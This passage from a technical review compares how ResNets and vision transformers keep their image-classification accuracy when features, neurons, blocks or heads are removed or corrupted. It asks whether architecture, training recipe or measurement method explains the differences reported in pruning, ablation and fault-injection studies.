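The first ResNet row is the most striking evidence for the architectural view. Losing a quarter of the features at that point reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to about chance level (0.1%), while the same loss does far less harm at every block of both transformers. ResNet's tolerance then rises with the number of channels, while the transformers, which have constant width, show no such trend, as the argument from width predicts. However, as the number of channels increases, the grid of positions also shrinks from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7, and fewer layers remain that could amplify the damage.

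Deeper in the network, the comparison reverses, and DeiT-B loses more accuracy than ResNet-50. Zeroing a quarter of the features lowered DeiT-B's accuracy, which is 81.7% when intact, by between 20 and 33 points. ResNet-50, which scores about 76% when intact, lost only about 7 points at its third stage and 2 at its fourth. On those rows alone, ResNet would seem the more robust design.

Naseer and colleagues caution that, because the architectures are so different, "comparison of these values will give little meaning". The row before pooling illustrates the problem. They suggest that little accuracy is lost there because of average pooling, and the arithmetic supports this if the zeros were scattered over the grid. Each channel has 49 values at this point. With a quarter of them set to zero, about 37 remain, and the channel's mean falls to roughly three quarters of its original value. Because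 this happens in every channel, all the neural features shrink by a similar factor, and so do the class scores, apart from their small constants. The order of the classes therefore barely changes. Even with 75% zeroed, each mean still includes about 12 of the original values.

Pooling could not have helped if whole channels had been zeroed, because the mean of 49 zeros is zero. The 75.7% therefore probably measures how well pooling compensates for missing values, not how well ResNet-50 classifies without a quarter of its neural features. The vision transformers have no matching row because they classify from the class token and do not use the final patch vectors.

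Other evidence suggests that the features at the end of ResNet-50 are partly redundant. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) trained a new linear classifier on a random 20% of these features to sort images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy was within 5% of that of one trained on all the features. Retraining makes this an easier test than ablation, and distinguishing ten classes takes less information than distinguishing a thousand, but the result shows that a convolutional network can also spread information over many units.

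The two transformers also differ from each other. With a quarter of the features zeroed, ViT-L was 14 to 26 points more accurate than DeiT-B at every block tested. Both are plain vision transformers, so the gap must come from size, training or both. Naseer and colleagues read ViT-L's results as a sign of redundancy in larger models.

Comparing block positions allows a rough check on the refilling mechanism that Naseer and colleagues did not make. The tested blocks were 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. After damage to the input of block 11, DeiT-B has only two blocks left to repair it, whereas ViT-L has 14. If refilling were DeiT-B's main protection, its accuracy should be lowest when block 11 is damaged. It was lowest there with 75% of the input zeroed, at 10.9%, but highest there with 25% zeroed, at 62.0%. Late damage also has fewer blocks left to spread through, so the two effects may be counteracting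 each other.

### Pruning the two kinds of network

Pruning offers more comparisons, though most involve retraining. In *Global Vision Transformer Pruning with Hessian-Aware Saliency*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2021) cut a DeiT-B from 17.6 to 6.8 billion operations per image, a factor of 2.6, and its accuracy fell only from 83.36% to 83.29%. They compared this with a twofold reduction that others had achieved on ResNets without losing accuracy, and concluded that vision transformers are easier to prune.

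That conclusion rests on two different pruning methods. Yang and colleagues also retrained the pruned network to imitate both the original DeiT-B and a convolutional network, which may have restored abilities lost in pruning. DeiT-B starts with more than four times as many operations as ResNet-50, so it may have had more unnecessary operations to remove.

More usefully, Yang and colleagues found that the spare capacity in DeiT-B is uneven. They estimated how sharply the training error would respond to changes in each part of the network. The parts that attention heads use to select patches were only about a quarter to a third as sensitive, per neuron, as the MLP layers and the parts that carry information between patches. The middle blocks also needed more units than the first and last. They point out that the standard layer sizes of vision transformers were inherited from language models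 and may not suit images. If that is right, some of the tolerance reflects oversized layers, and a convolutional network with oversized layers might show it too.

In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and a ViT on four sets of medical images, scored each neuron's contribution to the predictions using ten training images per class, and zeroed the weights of the lowest-scoring neurons. The ViT usually kept its accuracy beyond 65 to 80% pruning, while VGG-19 tolerated about 50% and ResNet-50 about 30%.

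They take the ViT's result as a sign of greater redundancy or richer features, and they suggest that ResNet's residual connections entangle information across neurons. The suggestion about ResNet is hard to reconcile with the ViT's result, because a ViT also has a residual connection around every attention and MLP step. It also contradicts the usual argument that residual connections protect the network. VGG-19 is a convolutional network and did better than ResNet-50, so the ranking does not simply separate transformers from convolutional networks. Size could explain part of the ranking, because VGG-19 and the ViT both have several times as many weights as ResNet-50. The tasks were also small. One of the datasets has only two classes, normal and abnormal X-rays, and a network that had to separate a thousand classes would have fewer spare neurons.

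The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*. They removed the MLP neurons whose activations varied least from image to image and replaced each with its mean. If hᵢ is the neuron's activation and μᵢ its mean, the expected squared error of this replacement is

E[(hᵢ − μᵢ)²] = σᵢ²

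which is the neuron's variance, so the least variable neurons cost the least to replace. They applied the method to DeiT, to Swin (a transformer that, like ResNet, has narrow early stages and wide late ones) and to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with transformer-style MLP layers. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that each network kept before any retraining.

| Network | MLP neurons removed (tiny, small, base) | Tiny | Small | Base |
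|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 50%, 50%, 50% | 55% | 81% | 81% |
| DeiT | 45%, 50%, 55% | 69% | 81% | 70% |
| Swin | 45%, 50%, 55% | 68% | 81% | 74% |
| ConvNeXt | 50%, 50%, 50% | 20% | 37% | 67% |

Swin and ConvNeXt are the best pair to compare. Their tiny versions both have about 28 million weights and their base versions about 88 million, both have narrow early stages, and the paper describes all the networks as trained on ImageNet. Yet the tiny Swin kept 68% of its accuracy and the tiny ConvNeXt kept 20%. Neither narrow early stages nor the total number of weights can explain that difference.

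Berisha and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each network is in its MLP layers. ConvNeXt's convolutions have few weights, so its MLP layers hold most of its capacity. Pruning an equal share of neurons therefore removed 53 to 56% of ConvNeXt's weights, but only 25 to 36% of Swin's. A ConvNeXt that lost only a third of its weights might have done as well as Swin. This is still an effect of architecture, but it has little to do with refilling or parallel heads.

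The gap also depends on model size. ConvNeXt's retention rises from 20% to 67% between the tiny and base versions, and the base ConvNeXt kept a larger share of its accuracy than the tiny DeiT did at the same pruning rate. ConvNeXt's pruning rates are also somewhat uncertain, because a table of running times in the same paper lists them as 45, 50 and 55%, with the same speed-ups. If those rates are correct, ConvNeXt should be compared with the second DeiT row, and the gap at base size shrinks from about 14 points to 4.

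When Berisha and colleagues removed half of DeiT-B's MLP neurons, accuracy was 66% if they replaced each neuron's output with its mean and 26% if they did not. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the high accuracy Liu and colleagues report after zeroing up to half of the neurons at random. The two groups used different trained networks, and neurons that vary little may still have large constant outputs that later layers rely on.

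### Errors in the arithmetic

Radiation and electrical faults occasionally flip a bit inside a computer chip. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated such faults in four transformers and two ResNets by flipping random bits in the results of multiplications and additions. They tested each network on 10,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy when about 3 in every 10 billion bits were wrong, while two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24, began to lose accuracy at about 9 in 10 billion. Accuracy also fell more gradually in the transformers than in the ResNets, which both dropped quickly to zero.

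Xue and colleagues defined this error rate per bit of the network's operations, not per lost unit, so a network that does more arithmetic has more flips at the same rate. Swin-T performs about 2.5 times as many operations per image as ResNet-18. At the error rates where each network's accuracy began to fall, Swin-T therefore had roughly seven times as many flips, so the rates understate its advantage. But a flip affects one number in one calculation, whereas zeroing a channel in ResNet-18's first stage erases all 3,136 values in its grid. A flip can also make a number enormous, while zero ablation only removes values. So a network that withstands one kind of damage may still be vulnerable to the other.

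The location of the damage supports part of the architectural view. Protecting the attention steps from errors restored much less accuracy than protecting the MLP layers. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function inside each head, which converts the head's score for each patch into a number between 0 and 1 and so limits how far an error can travel. This is an effect of design, but it protects against extreme values and would do little to replace a missing unit. The wide MLP layers were the most fragile part of the transformers, although the argument from width implies that they should be well protected. They also perform a large share of the arithmetic and so receive many of the flips.

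Size is less of a problem in this comparison than in the others, since CaiT-XXS-24 and ResNet-18 both have about 12 million weights. But Xue and colleagues did not control for training, because they compared networks that other groups had already trained with different recipes.

### Spread out, or concentrated in a few neurons

Removing units at random is more likely to miss a few important ones when the share removed is small. If a layer relied on only ten of its neurons, removing a random 1% of the layer would miss all ten about nine times out of ten, while removing a random half would usually take out about five of them. Liu and colleagues found tolerance of 30 to 50% losses, which is therefore better evidence that information is spread out than any test that removes only a few random units.

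Targeted removal shows that transformers do have important units. Kwon and colleagues searched transformers for circuits, connected groups of units that together represent a concept. Removing the units in these circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it by 0.81.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, removed one neuron per layer. For each image, they went layer by layer, picking the MLP neuron that, together with those already picked, contributed most to the probability of the correct class. Zeroing these neurons in a ViT-Base, 12 out of 36,864, lowered accuracy by 2.4%. Zeroing the most active neuron in each layer instead changed it by less than 0.1%. In a larger ViT, zeroing the 24 picked neurons lowered accuracy by 5.3%, so greater size did not make the network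 more robust to this kind of removal.

In another test, Wang and colleagues protected the most influential neurons in each layer and zeroed random subsets of the rest. Accuracy held up well, and they conclude that most neurons in a ViT are redundant and only a few matter. This differs from the view that information is spread over many units, although under both views, removing a random neuron should usually have little effect. The test may also overstate how well accuracy holds up. They chose the protected neurons separately for each class, and if they then used each class's own set on images of that class, the choice of neurons gave the network information about the correct answer.

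Wang and colleagues also tested MAE-B-16, a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images before it was trained to classify them. It has 12 layers and the same width as their ViT-Base, which also has 12 layers. Zeroing one chosen neuron per layer lowered its accuracy by 26.5%, about eleven times the drop in ViT-Base. Because the two architectures are almost identical, most of that difference probably comes from training.

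## The view that training matters more than architecture

MAE-B-16 and ViT-Base have nearly the same architecture but were trained differently, and the contrast between them is typical of the evidence that training matters more. If training can make that much difference between two such similar models, it could also explain much of the gap between a downloaded ResNet and a downloaded ViT.

Training could affect how well a network tolerates losing features in several ways. A network that learns from more data has more patterns to store, so it has less spare capacity. A network that learns to match images with captions, as CLIP does, has to distinguish far more than a thousand classes. Regularisation also matters, because dropout trains a network to work without some of its units, and stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks at random during training, trains it to work without some of its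 blocks.

Most of the evidence comes from removing entire blocks. Removing a block from a ViT takes out an attention step and an MLP step, leaving only the residual stream to carry the patch vectors to the next block. This is much cruder than ablating one unit, but researchers have done it on many models that share an architecture but were trained differently.

### Pre-training on more data

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) removed blocks from ViT-Base and the larger ViT-Large, using versions of each with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had pre-trained separate copies on ImageNet, on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) and on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images. All the copies then had further training on ImageNet, so they all did the same task.

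Bhojanapalli and colleagues could remove any single block except the first without a large loss of accuracy, which matches earlier findings about ResNets. They then removed several random blocks at a time, always keeping the first, and averaged the results over 25 random choices. Smaller models lost accuracy faster than larger ones, and models pre-trained on more data were less robust to the removals. The paper shows the results only as curves, so the size of this last effect is hard to state.

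Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that models with more pre-training use more of their capacity. The accuracy of the intact networks fits this suggestion. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-Large reached 76.5% and ViT-Base 77.9% (both with 16-pixel patches), even though ViT-Large has 3.6 times as many weights. After pre-training on JFT-300M, ViT-Large reached 87.1% and ViT-Base 84.1%. The extra weights seem to have helped only when there was enough training data.

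The same result could arise without any difference in spare capacity. Pre-training on JFT-300M raised ViT-Large's accuracy by more than 10 points. The extra images the pre-trained network classified correctly are presumably the harder ones, and if it got them right by a narrow margin, any disturbance would flip those classifications first. It would then lose more points because it had more borderline correct classifications. Comparing the two versions only on images that both classify correctly would help separate these explanations. The training recipes may also have differed in regularisation, since small datasets usually need more of it, and heavier dropout alone could make a network more tolerant of disturbance.

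### Where the answer is written

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) compared a wider range of training methods. Of its six networks, DeiT, Swin and MaxViT (a transformer that also contains convolutions) learned from ImageNet labels, while DINO learned from ImageNet images without labels. The other two learned from much larger collections. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, used 142 million unlabeled images, and a version of CLIP used part of a collection of two billion captioned images.

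Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced each layer's contribution to the final image vector with its average over the dataset, starting with the last layer and working backwards. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 dropped to zero after the last few layers were replaced. The accuracy of the four networks trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were replaced. The researchers conclude that training on ImageNet leads a network to encode useful features redundantly across layers.

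DINO is the most informative case because it learned without labels, like DINOv2, but declined gradually, like the supervised networks. The divide therefore seems to depend on the training data rather than the use of labels. But DINOv2 also differs from DINO in parts of its training method, so data may not be the whole cause.

A bigger problem with reading this as redundancy is that Balasubramanian and colleagues removed only each layer's direct effect on the final vector, leaving its indirect effects through later layers in place. Gandelsman and colleagues did the same with CLIP.

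Suppose each of the last four layers in one network adds 1 to a "duck" score for duck images and 0 for hen images, and the network classifies an image as a duck if the total is above 2. With equal numbers of ducks and hens, each layer's average contribution is 0.5. If we replace the contributions of three layers with this average, ducks score 2.5 and hens 1.5, so the network still classifies every image correctly. In a second network, only the last layer adds to the score, contributing 4 for ducks and 0 for hens. Replacing that contribution with its average gives every image a score of 2, so the score no longer distinguishes ducks from hens.

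The test measures how many layers represent the answer in a form the classifier can use, not how many units a network can lose and still reach that answer. The second network would therefore look far more fragile, even if it had detected the bill in six separate places earlier and could lose any five of them. All four layers of the first network may depend on a single early unit.

The early layers illustrate the difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the first few layers of all six networks contribute little to the output, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the first block is the one a ViT can't do without. That block matters because later blocks build on its output. The gradual decline of the ImageNet networks is still evidence of some redundancy, since the remaining contributions were enough to classify many images. The sudden decline of CLIP and DINOv2 is much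 weaker evidence that those networks lack redundancy.

### Two recipes for one architecture

ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have identical architectures, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of training. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed blocks from both models without retraining them. Their ViT-Base had been trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet, while their DeiT-Base had been trained on ImageNet alone, with strong augmentation and regularisation. The standard DeiT recipe includes stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training and so directly trains the network to work with blocks missing.

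They chose blocks by comparing each block's input with its output. If x and y are the vectors for one patch before and after the block, its importance score is

S = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

averaged over patches and images. A score near 0 means that the block hardly changes the direction of the vectors, and Viespoli and Nanni removed the lowest-scoring blocks first. They also tried a gentler method from Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *TOAST*, which replaces a run of adjacent blocks with a single linear map fitted to imitate them. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for both methods. For the linear map, it uses the run of blocks that gave the highest accuracy on 2,000 training images.

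| Blocks lost (of 12) | ViT-Base, blocks removed | DeiT-Base, blocks removed | ViT-Base, linear map instead | DeiT-Base, linear map instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 81.8% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 81.4% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 79.2% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 77.5% | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 72.2% | 21.8% | 58.8% |

Removing one block lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by 7 points and DeiT-Base's by less than half a point. With four blocks removed, ViT-Base was close to useless, while DeiT-Base still classified most images correctly. This is the clearest evidence for the training view, although the two training recipes differ in both data and regularisation, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

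The choice of blocks explains part of the gap. The four lowest-scoring blocks in ViT-Base are adjacent, the seventh to the tenth, so removing them takes out one continuous section of the network. In DeiT-Base they are the third, fourth, tenth and twelfth. In the linear-map columns, both networks lose adjacent blocks, which removes this difference. DeiT-Base still did better at every step, losing 23 points after four blocks against 59 for ViT-Base. However, its advantage depended on a good choice of blocks. When Viespoli and Nanni chose the run of blocks that the linear map could approximate most closely, DeiT-Base fell to 14.1% after four blocks, below ViT-Base's 21.8%.

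Cannistraci and colleagues replaced one block at a time and found that DeiT was most sensitive in its first blocks, DINOv2 in its last, and ViT at both ends. These differences more likely come from training than from architecture, because all three models are plain vision transformers with nearly the same design. Cannistraci and colleagues instead call the sensitivity pattern an intrinsic property of the architecture, because each model's pattern was the same on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

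### Why ViT seemed more robust in 2021

Removing the block that looked most dispensable caused a 7-point loss, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 finding that almost any block can be removed. Differences between the checkpoints explain some of this discrepancy. Viespoli and Nanni's ViT-Base was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which places it among the models that Bhojanapalli and colleagues found less tolerant of block removal. It also used 224-pixel images, which give 196 patches, while most of the 2021 models used 384-pixel images, which give 576. More patches might help a network recover lost information, though neither group tested this.

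Viespoli and Nanni's score may also have identified the wrong block. They computed it from 512 enlarged images that were originally only 64 pixels wide. When they used 500 ordinary ImageNet training images instead, removing the lowest-scoring block lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by 4.3 points. The score also averages over all the vectors in the network, and only one in 197 of these is the class token. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that in the later blocks of a ViT the patch vectors change little while the class token changes quickly. A late block can therefore seem unimportant by this score even when the classifier needs it.

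The rest of the disagreement may be about wording. Bhojanapalli and colleagues wrote that removing a block did not substantially reduce accuracy, and a loss of about 4 points may fit that description. The two studies agree better on removing several blocks at once, since the smaller ViTs also lost accuracy quickly in the 2021 study.

The fall to 3.3% also overstates how much information the four blocks held. Viespoli and Nanni trained new linear classifiers on the output of the damaged ViT-Base for 12 other datasets, with between 3 and 44 classes. The new classifiers averaged 77.3%, against 79.3% for the intact network. These tasks are easier than ImageNet, but the result suggests that the damaged network still produced useful vectors that its original classifier could no longer use. DeiT's training may have made its classifier better at handling such altered vectors, whether or not it also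 spread information over more blocks.

A new classifier helped DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, much less. The large version averaged 84.9% on the same 12 datasets when intact, 77.2% with 4 of its 24 blocks removed, and 57.1% with 8 removed. Its developers had trained it to imitate a network with about 7 billion weights. Viespoli and Nanni guess that compressing such a large network into a smaller one left little capacity unused.

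### Smaller parts: heads, patches and neurons

If training explains the contrast between ViT and DeiT, the same contrast should appear when the networks lose smaller parts. In *HEART-ViT*, Uddin, Seymour and Baidya (2025) removed attention heads and image patches from both networks. For each image, they kept the heads and patches whose removal they estimated would raise the error most. The table shows how much accuracy each network lost on ImageNet before any retraining. ViT-Base started at 81.5% and DeiT-Base at 81.8%.

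| Patches removed | Heads removed | Points lost, ViT-Base | Points lost, DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 40% | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 60% | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 40% | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| 60% | 60% | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 30.9 | 41.8 |
| 80% | 80% | 39.3 | 25.7 |

Neither network has a consistent advantage. Both lost less than 2 points when they lost 80% of their heads but only 20% of the patches, so removing heads produced almost no difference between them. They differ greatly only when most of the patches are gone, and removing patches tests the loss of parts of the image, not the loss of units.

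Uddin and colleagues conclude that DeiT is more resilient to extreme pruning, and they credit distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another one. However, the results at the two most extreme settings conflict. Their DeiT may also not be distilled, because its starting accuracy of 81.8% matches that of the undistilled DeiT-Base in Viespoli and Nanni's study. Oddly, with 80% of the patches gone, DeiT was 16 points more accurate with 80% of its heads removed than with 20% removed. The DeiT accuracies in Uddin and colleagues' main text are also 2.19 points lower than those in their tables, though the losses are the same because the baseline is lower too.

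The weak contrast may itself result from training. Uddin and colleagues prepared both networks with nearly the same recipe before pruning them, including the same augmentation and similar amounts of stochastic depth. If ViT and DeiT differ because of their training recipes, this similarity would have removed much of the difference.

In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) tested five networks of ViT-Base size that differ mainly in training. They removed MLP neurons and attention heads together, without retraining, and classified each image by the labels of the most similar training images. With 40% of the computation removed, every earlier method for choosing what to remove left accuracy below 30% on DINOv3 and on SigLIPv2, which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. DeiT was easier to prune, and with up to 30% removed, the best earlier method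 stayed within a point of the new method proposed in the paper.

Their method scores every neuron and head, and adjusts the scores to minimise the pruned network's error at many pruning levels. With the same 40% removed, it kept DINOv3 at 69.4% and SigLIPv2 at 61.1%. So both networks had many redundant units that earlier methods had failed to find. Training seems to have affected how much the result of pruning depends on choosing the right units, and a researcher who tests with only one selection method could mistake this for a lack of redundancy.

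Simoncini and colleagues removed half of the computation from a much larger DINOv3, and its accuracy fell by only 0.8%. This result is hard to reconcile with the guess that DINOv3 has little spare capacity. The model may have spare neurons and heads in many blocks but few blocks that it can lose entirely.

### Size and depth within one recipe

Supporters of the architectural view can reply that size and depth still matter when the training stays the same. Larger ViTs tolerated block removal better in the 2021 study. Among Balasubramanian and colleagues' ImageNet networks, MaxViT, which has more layers than DeiT, lost very little accuracy when they ablated its last four layers. Cannistraci and colleagues found that replacing the most sensitive block reduced accuracy by up to 17.0% in small models and up to 9.2% in base-sized ones, excluding one outlier block in the base-sized DINOv2.

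The contrast within DINOv2 is larger. When Cannistraci and colleagues removed one of the 12 blocks of the base version, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 28.8%, even though they trained a new classifier afterwards. Viespoli and Nanni removed 8 of the 40 blocks in the giant version, and accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.7%. These tests differ in the choice of blocks as well as in model size. Viespoli and Nanni removed the blocks that looked least important, and removing a different block from the base version lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Replacing the block that caused the 46-point drop with a linear map brought accuracy back to 73.0%, so the network needed what that block did, even though it was simple.

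Comparing networks by the number of blocks removed also favours deep ones, because one block is 8% of DeiT-Base but only 2.5% of DINOv2-Giant. By the share of blocks removed, DeiT-Base held up about as well as DINOv2-Giant despite having far fewer blocks. DeiT-Base lost 4 points with 25% of its blocks removed and 14 with 42% removed, while DINOv2-Giant lost about 5 points with 30% removed and 21 with 40% removed. ViT-Base lost 43 points with 25% removed. In these figures, the training recipe makes more difference than depth.

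Viespoli and Nanni also tested SwinV2-Base, which has 24 blocks in four stages. It kept 96% of its original 84.7% accuracy after losing 8 attention steps and reached 71.7% after losing 16 attention and MLP steps. It was less tolerant of losing whole blocks. DINOv2-Giant, by contrast, kept 98% of its accuracy without 10 whole blocks but only 84% without 10 attention steps, although removing whole blocks takes away more of the network. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the part removed, and depth alone can't explain that.

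Berisha and colleagues' comparison of Swin and ConvNeXt is the best evidence that architecture matters when training is similar. It shows that training is not the only influence, but it does not include a ResNet or networks trained on different amounts of data.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues used ResNets and ViTs pre-trained on the same three datasets to compare how well the two families classify altered images, but they removed blocks only from the ViTs. Removing equal shares of blocks from the ResNets would be a more direct test. It would show whether more data also makes convolutional networks less tolerant of losing blocks, and how much of the difference between the families remains when both are trained on the same images.

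## The view that the way of removing units produces much of the difference

Training ResNets and ViTs on the same images would rule out differences in training images as an explanation for the gap between them. Experimenters would still have to choose what to remove and how. According to the measurement view, these choices produce much of the difference that researchers have attributed to architecture or training.

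### What 15% of a network means

Shah and colleagues zeroed random subsets of the components in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. They report that removing 15% of them significantly reduced accuracy for ResNets but not for ViTs, and conclude that ViTs are more robust to zero ablation. Few other experiments apply one procedure to both families without retraining, so what this procedure removed is worth checking.

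Fifteen per cent is about 3,400 of the ResNet's 22,720 filters, but about 12,400 of the ViT's 82,944 weight rows. The rows also have several different functions. The standard dimensions of ViT-Base account for the 6,912 rows in each layer as follows.

| Rows per layer | What they compute |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | The hidden neurons of the MLP |
| 1,536 | The numbers that decide which patches each attention head draws on |
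| 768 | The information that the heads pass on |
| 1,536 | What attention and the MLP add to the residual stream |

More than a fifth of the ViT's rows only set the attention weights. Yang and colleagues found this part of DeiT-B much less sensitive than the MLP layers, and the ResNet's list has no equivalent. A random 15% of the ViT's rows therefore includes nearly 2,800 that can probably be removed with little effect. Removing 15% of the MLP neurons alone might make the ViT look less robust.

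The two lists match well in the number of places where damage can build up. The ResNet's filters are in 49 successive layers, and the ViT's rows are in 48 matrices.

Setting weights to zero also does different things in the two networks. In a ResNet, batch normalisation follows each filter and computes

output = γ(u − μ)/σ + β

where u is the filter's raw value, μ and σ are its stored mean and spread, and γ and β are learned constants. Over many images the output averages about β. If the experimenter zeroes the filter's weights, u is always 0 and the output is always β − γμ/σ. Suppose μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0. The channel normally averages 0, but after its "removal" it outputs 2 at every position of every image, which is two standard deviations above its average. Training does nothing to keep μ near zero, and most filters take inputs that are never negative, so such shifts may be common.

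A ViT row with zero weights outputs only its bias, because no stored mean is subtracted afterwards. Shah and colleagues describe zeroing the filters' weights but do not mention changing the normalisation constants. If they left the constants unchanged, the ResNet lost its filters and also received abnormal constant signals. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the ResNet's loss came from these signals.

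### Estimating each component's effect by regression

Shah and colleagues ran these removals to set up a method that they call COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It estimates how much each component contributes to the answer on one particular image. They zero a random 5% of the components, record the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and repeat this with 100,000 random sets for the ResNet-50 or 200,000 for the ViT. Then they fit a linear formula to the results:

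margin ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Here xᵢ is 1 if component *i* was kept and 0 if it was zeroed. The fitted wᵢ estimates how much keeping component *i* adds to the margin, averaged over many cases where other components are also missing. When the formula was tested on new random sets of removed components, its predicted margins for the ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones at 5% removed. The correlation was 0.34 when each component's effect was instead estimated by removing it alone.

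A small example shows why single removals predict so poorly. Suppose units A and B back each other up, so that the output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 if both are gone. As with the duck classifier's two units, single removals would score both at zero. Now suppose each unit goes missing independently with probability α. With A present, the output is always 1. With A missing, it is 1 only when B is present, which happens with probability 1 − α. The regression therefore gives A a weight of

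w_A = 1 − (1 − α) = α

or 0.05 if 5% of units are missing and 0.5 if half are. The importance of a backup unit is thus not a fixed property of the network, because it grows with the amount of other damage. Shah and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in the ResNet-50, where estimates made with 5% of components removed predicted small removals better, and estimates made with 10% removed predicted large removals better. They attribute it simply to the similarity between the sets used for fitting and testing, but backup units would produce it too. If one family has more backups than another, their accuracy curves may well cross, and a comparison at a single percentage would miss that.

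Shah and colleagues also tried a milder intervention, halving the components' outputs instead of zeroing them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the network's outputs stayed highly correlated with those of the intact network even when 30% of the filters had their outputs halved. The estimated effects closely resembled those from zeroing and predicted the effects of zeroing. So the choice of intervention changed the amount of damage much more than which filters mattered. If that holds for other networks, a ranking of units within one network is more trustworthy than a difference in accuracy loss between two networks.

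### Wide layers and retrained classifiers

Counting in percentages favours wide layers, and the final layers of these networks differ greatly in width. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* measured how many randomly chosen neural features a network could lose while keeping at least 90% of its accuracy on a new task. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and classifying 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of pet. The table gives the share of features each network could lose and, in brackets, roughly how many remain. All six networks were trained on ImageNet. ViT-S is a smaller relative of ViT-Base, and WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with wider blocks.

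| Network | Features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% (115) | 50% (192) | 50% (192) | 80% (77) |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 70% (115) | 50% (192) | 50% (192) | 70% (115) |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% (102) | 50% (256) | 50% (256) | 90% (51) |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% (205) | 50% (1,024) | 20% (1,638) | 90% (205) |
| WideResNet-50 | 2,048 | 95% (102) | 80% (410) | 50% (1,024) | 95% (102) |
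| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% (205) | 80% (819) | 80% (819) | 95% (205) |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 could lose 90% of its features and ViT-S/16 only 70%, so the ResNet looks more redundant by share. But the ResNet needed about 205 features and the ViT about 115, so the ViT did better by count. On the flowers task, the ViT did better by both measures. A study that tested only one task and reported only one measure could therefore have ranked either network first.

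Width and family don't explain all the differences. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 have equally wide final layers and similar designs, yet on CIFAR-100 one could lose half of its features and the other 80%. This ResNet-50 was unusually accurate on ImageNet, at 80.1%, which suggests a more modern training recipe than the WideResNet's. The researchers found that the training data and objective largely determine this kind of redundancy, in line with the training view.

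Another comparison isolated the effect of width by using versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer narrowed, and a version with only eight features needed nearly all of them. Width is part of the architecture, since a designer chooses it, but saying that width affects redundancy is a much weaker claim than saying that transformers spread information in some special way.

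The researchers trained a new classifier for every random subset, so these tests measured whether the subset still contained the information needed to classify images. An ablation would instead have tested whether the existing classifier could still use that information. In the earlier example, a classifier's "duck" score is 3A + 3B, where A and B both detect a flat bill. If the "hen" score is 4 instead of 2, zeroing A drops the "duck" score of a duck image from 6 to 3, and the classifier calls every duck a hen. A new classifier trained without A would give B a weight of 6 and recognize every duck.

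This difference may explain two apparent contradictions. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout in AlexNet's conv5 layer made single removals there less harmful, whereas *Diffused Redundancy* reports that dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect in ResNet-50. Dropout could train a classifier to tolerate the loss of some features without changing how much information is duplicated. Similarly, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs with more pre-training data tolerated the loss of blocks less well, but in *Diffused Redundancy* the two small ViTs were more redundant after training on the larger ImageNet-21k. Removing blocks is also very different from removing final features, so the retrained classifier may not be the whole explanation.

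### Copies in wide networks

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the features in the last hidden layer and zeroed the rest, without retraining any part of the network. They averaged the error over 500 random subsets. Their main networks were widened 28-layer ResNets with 512 final features for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

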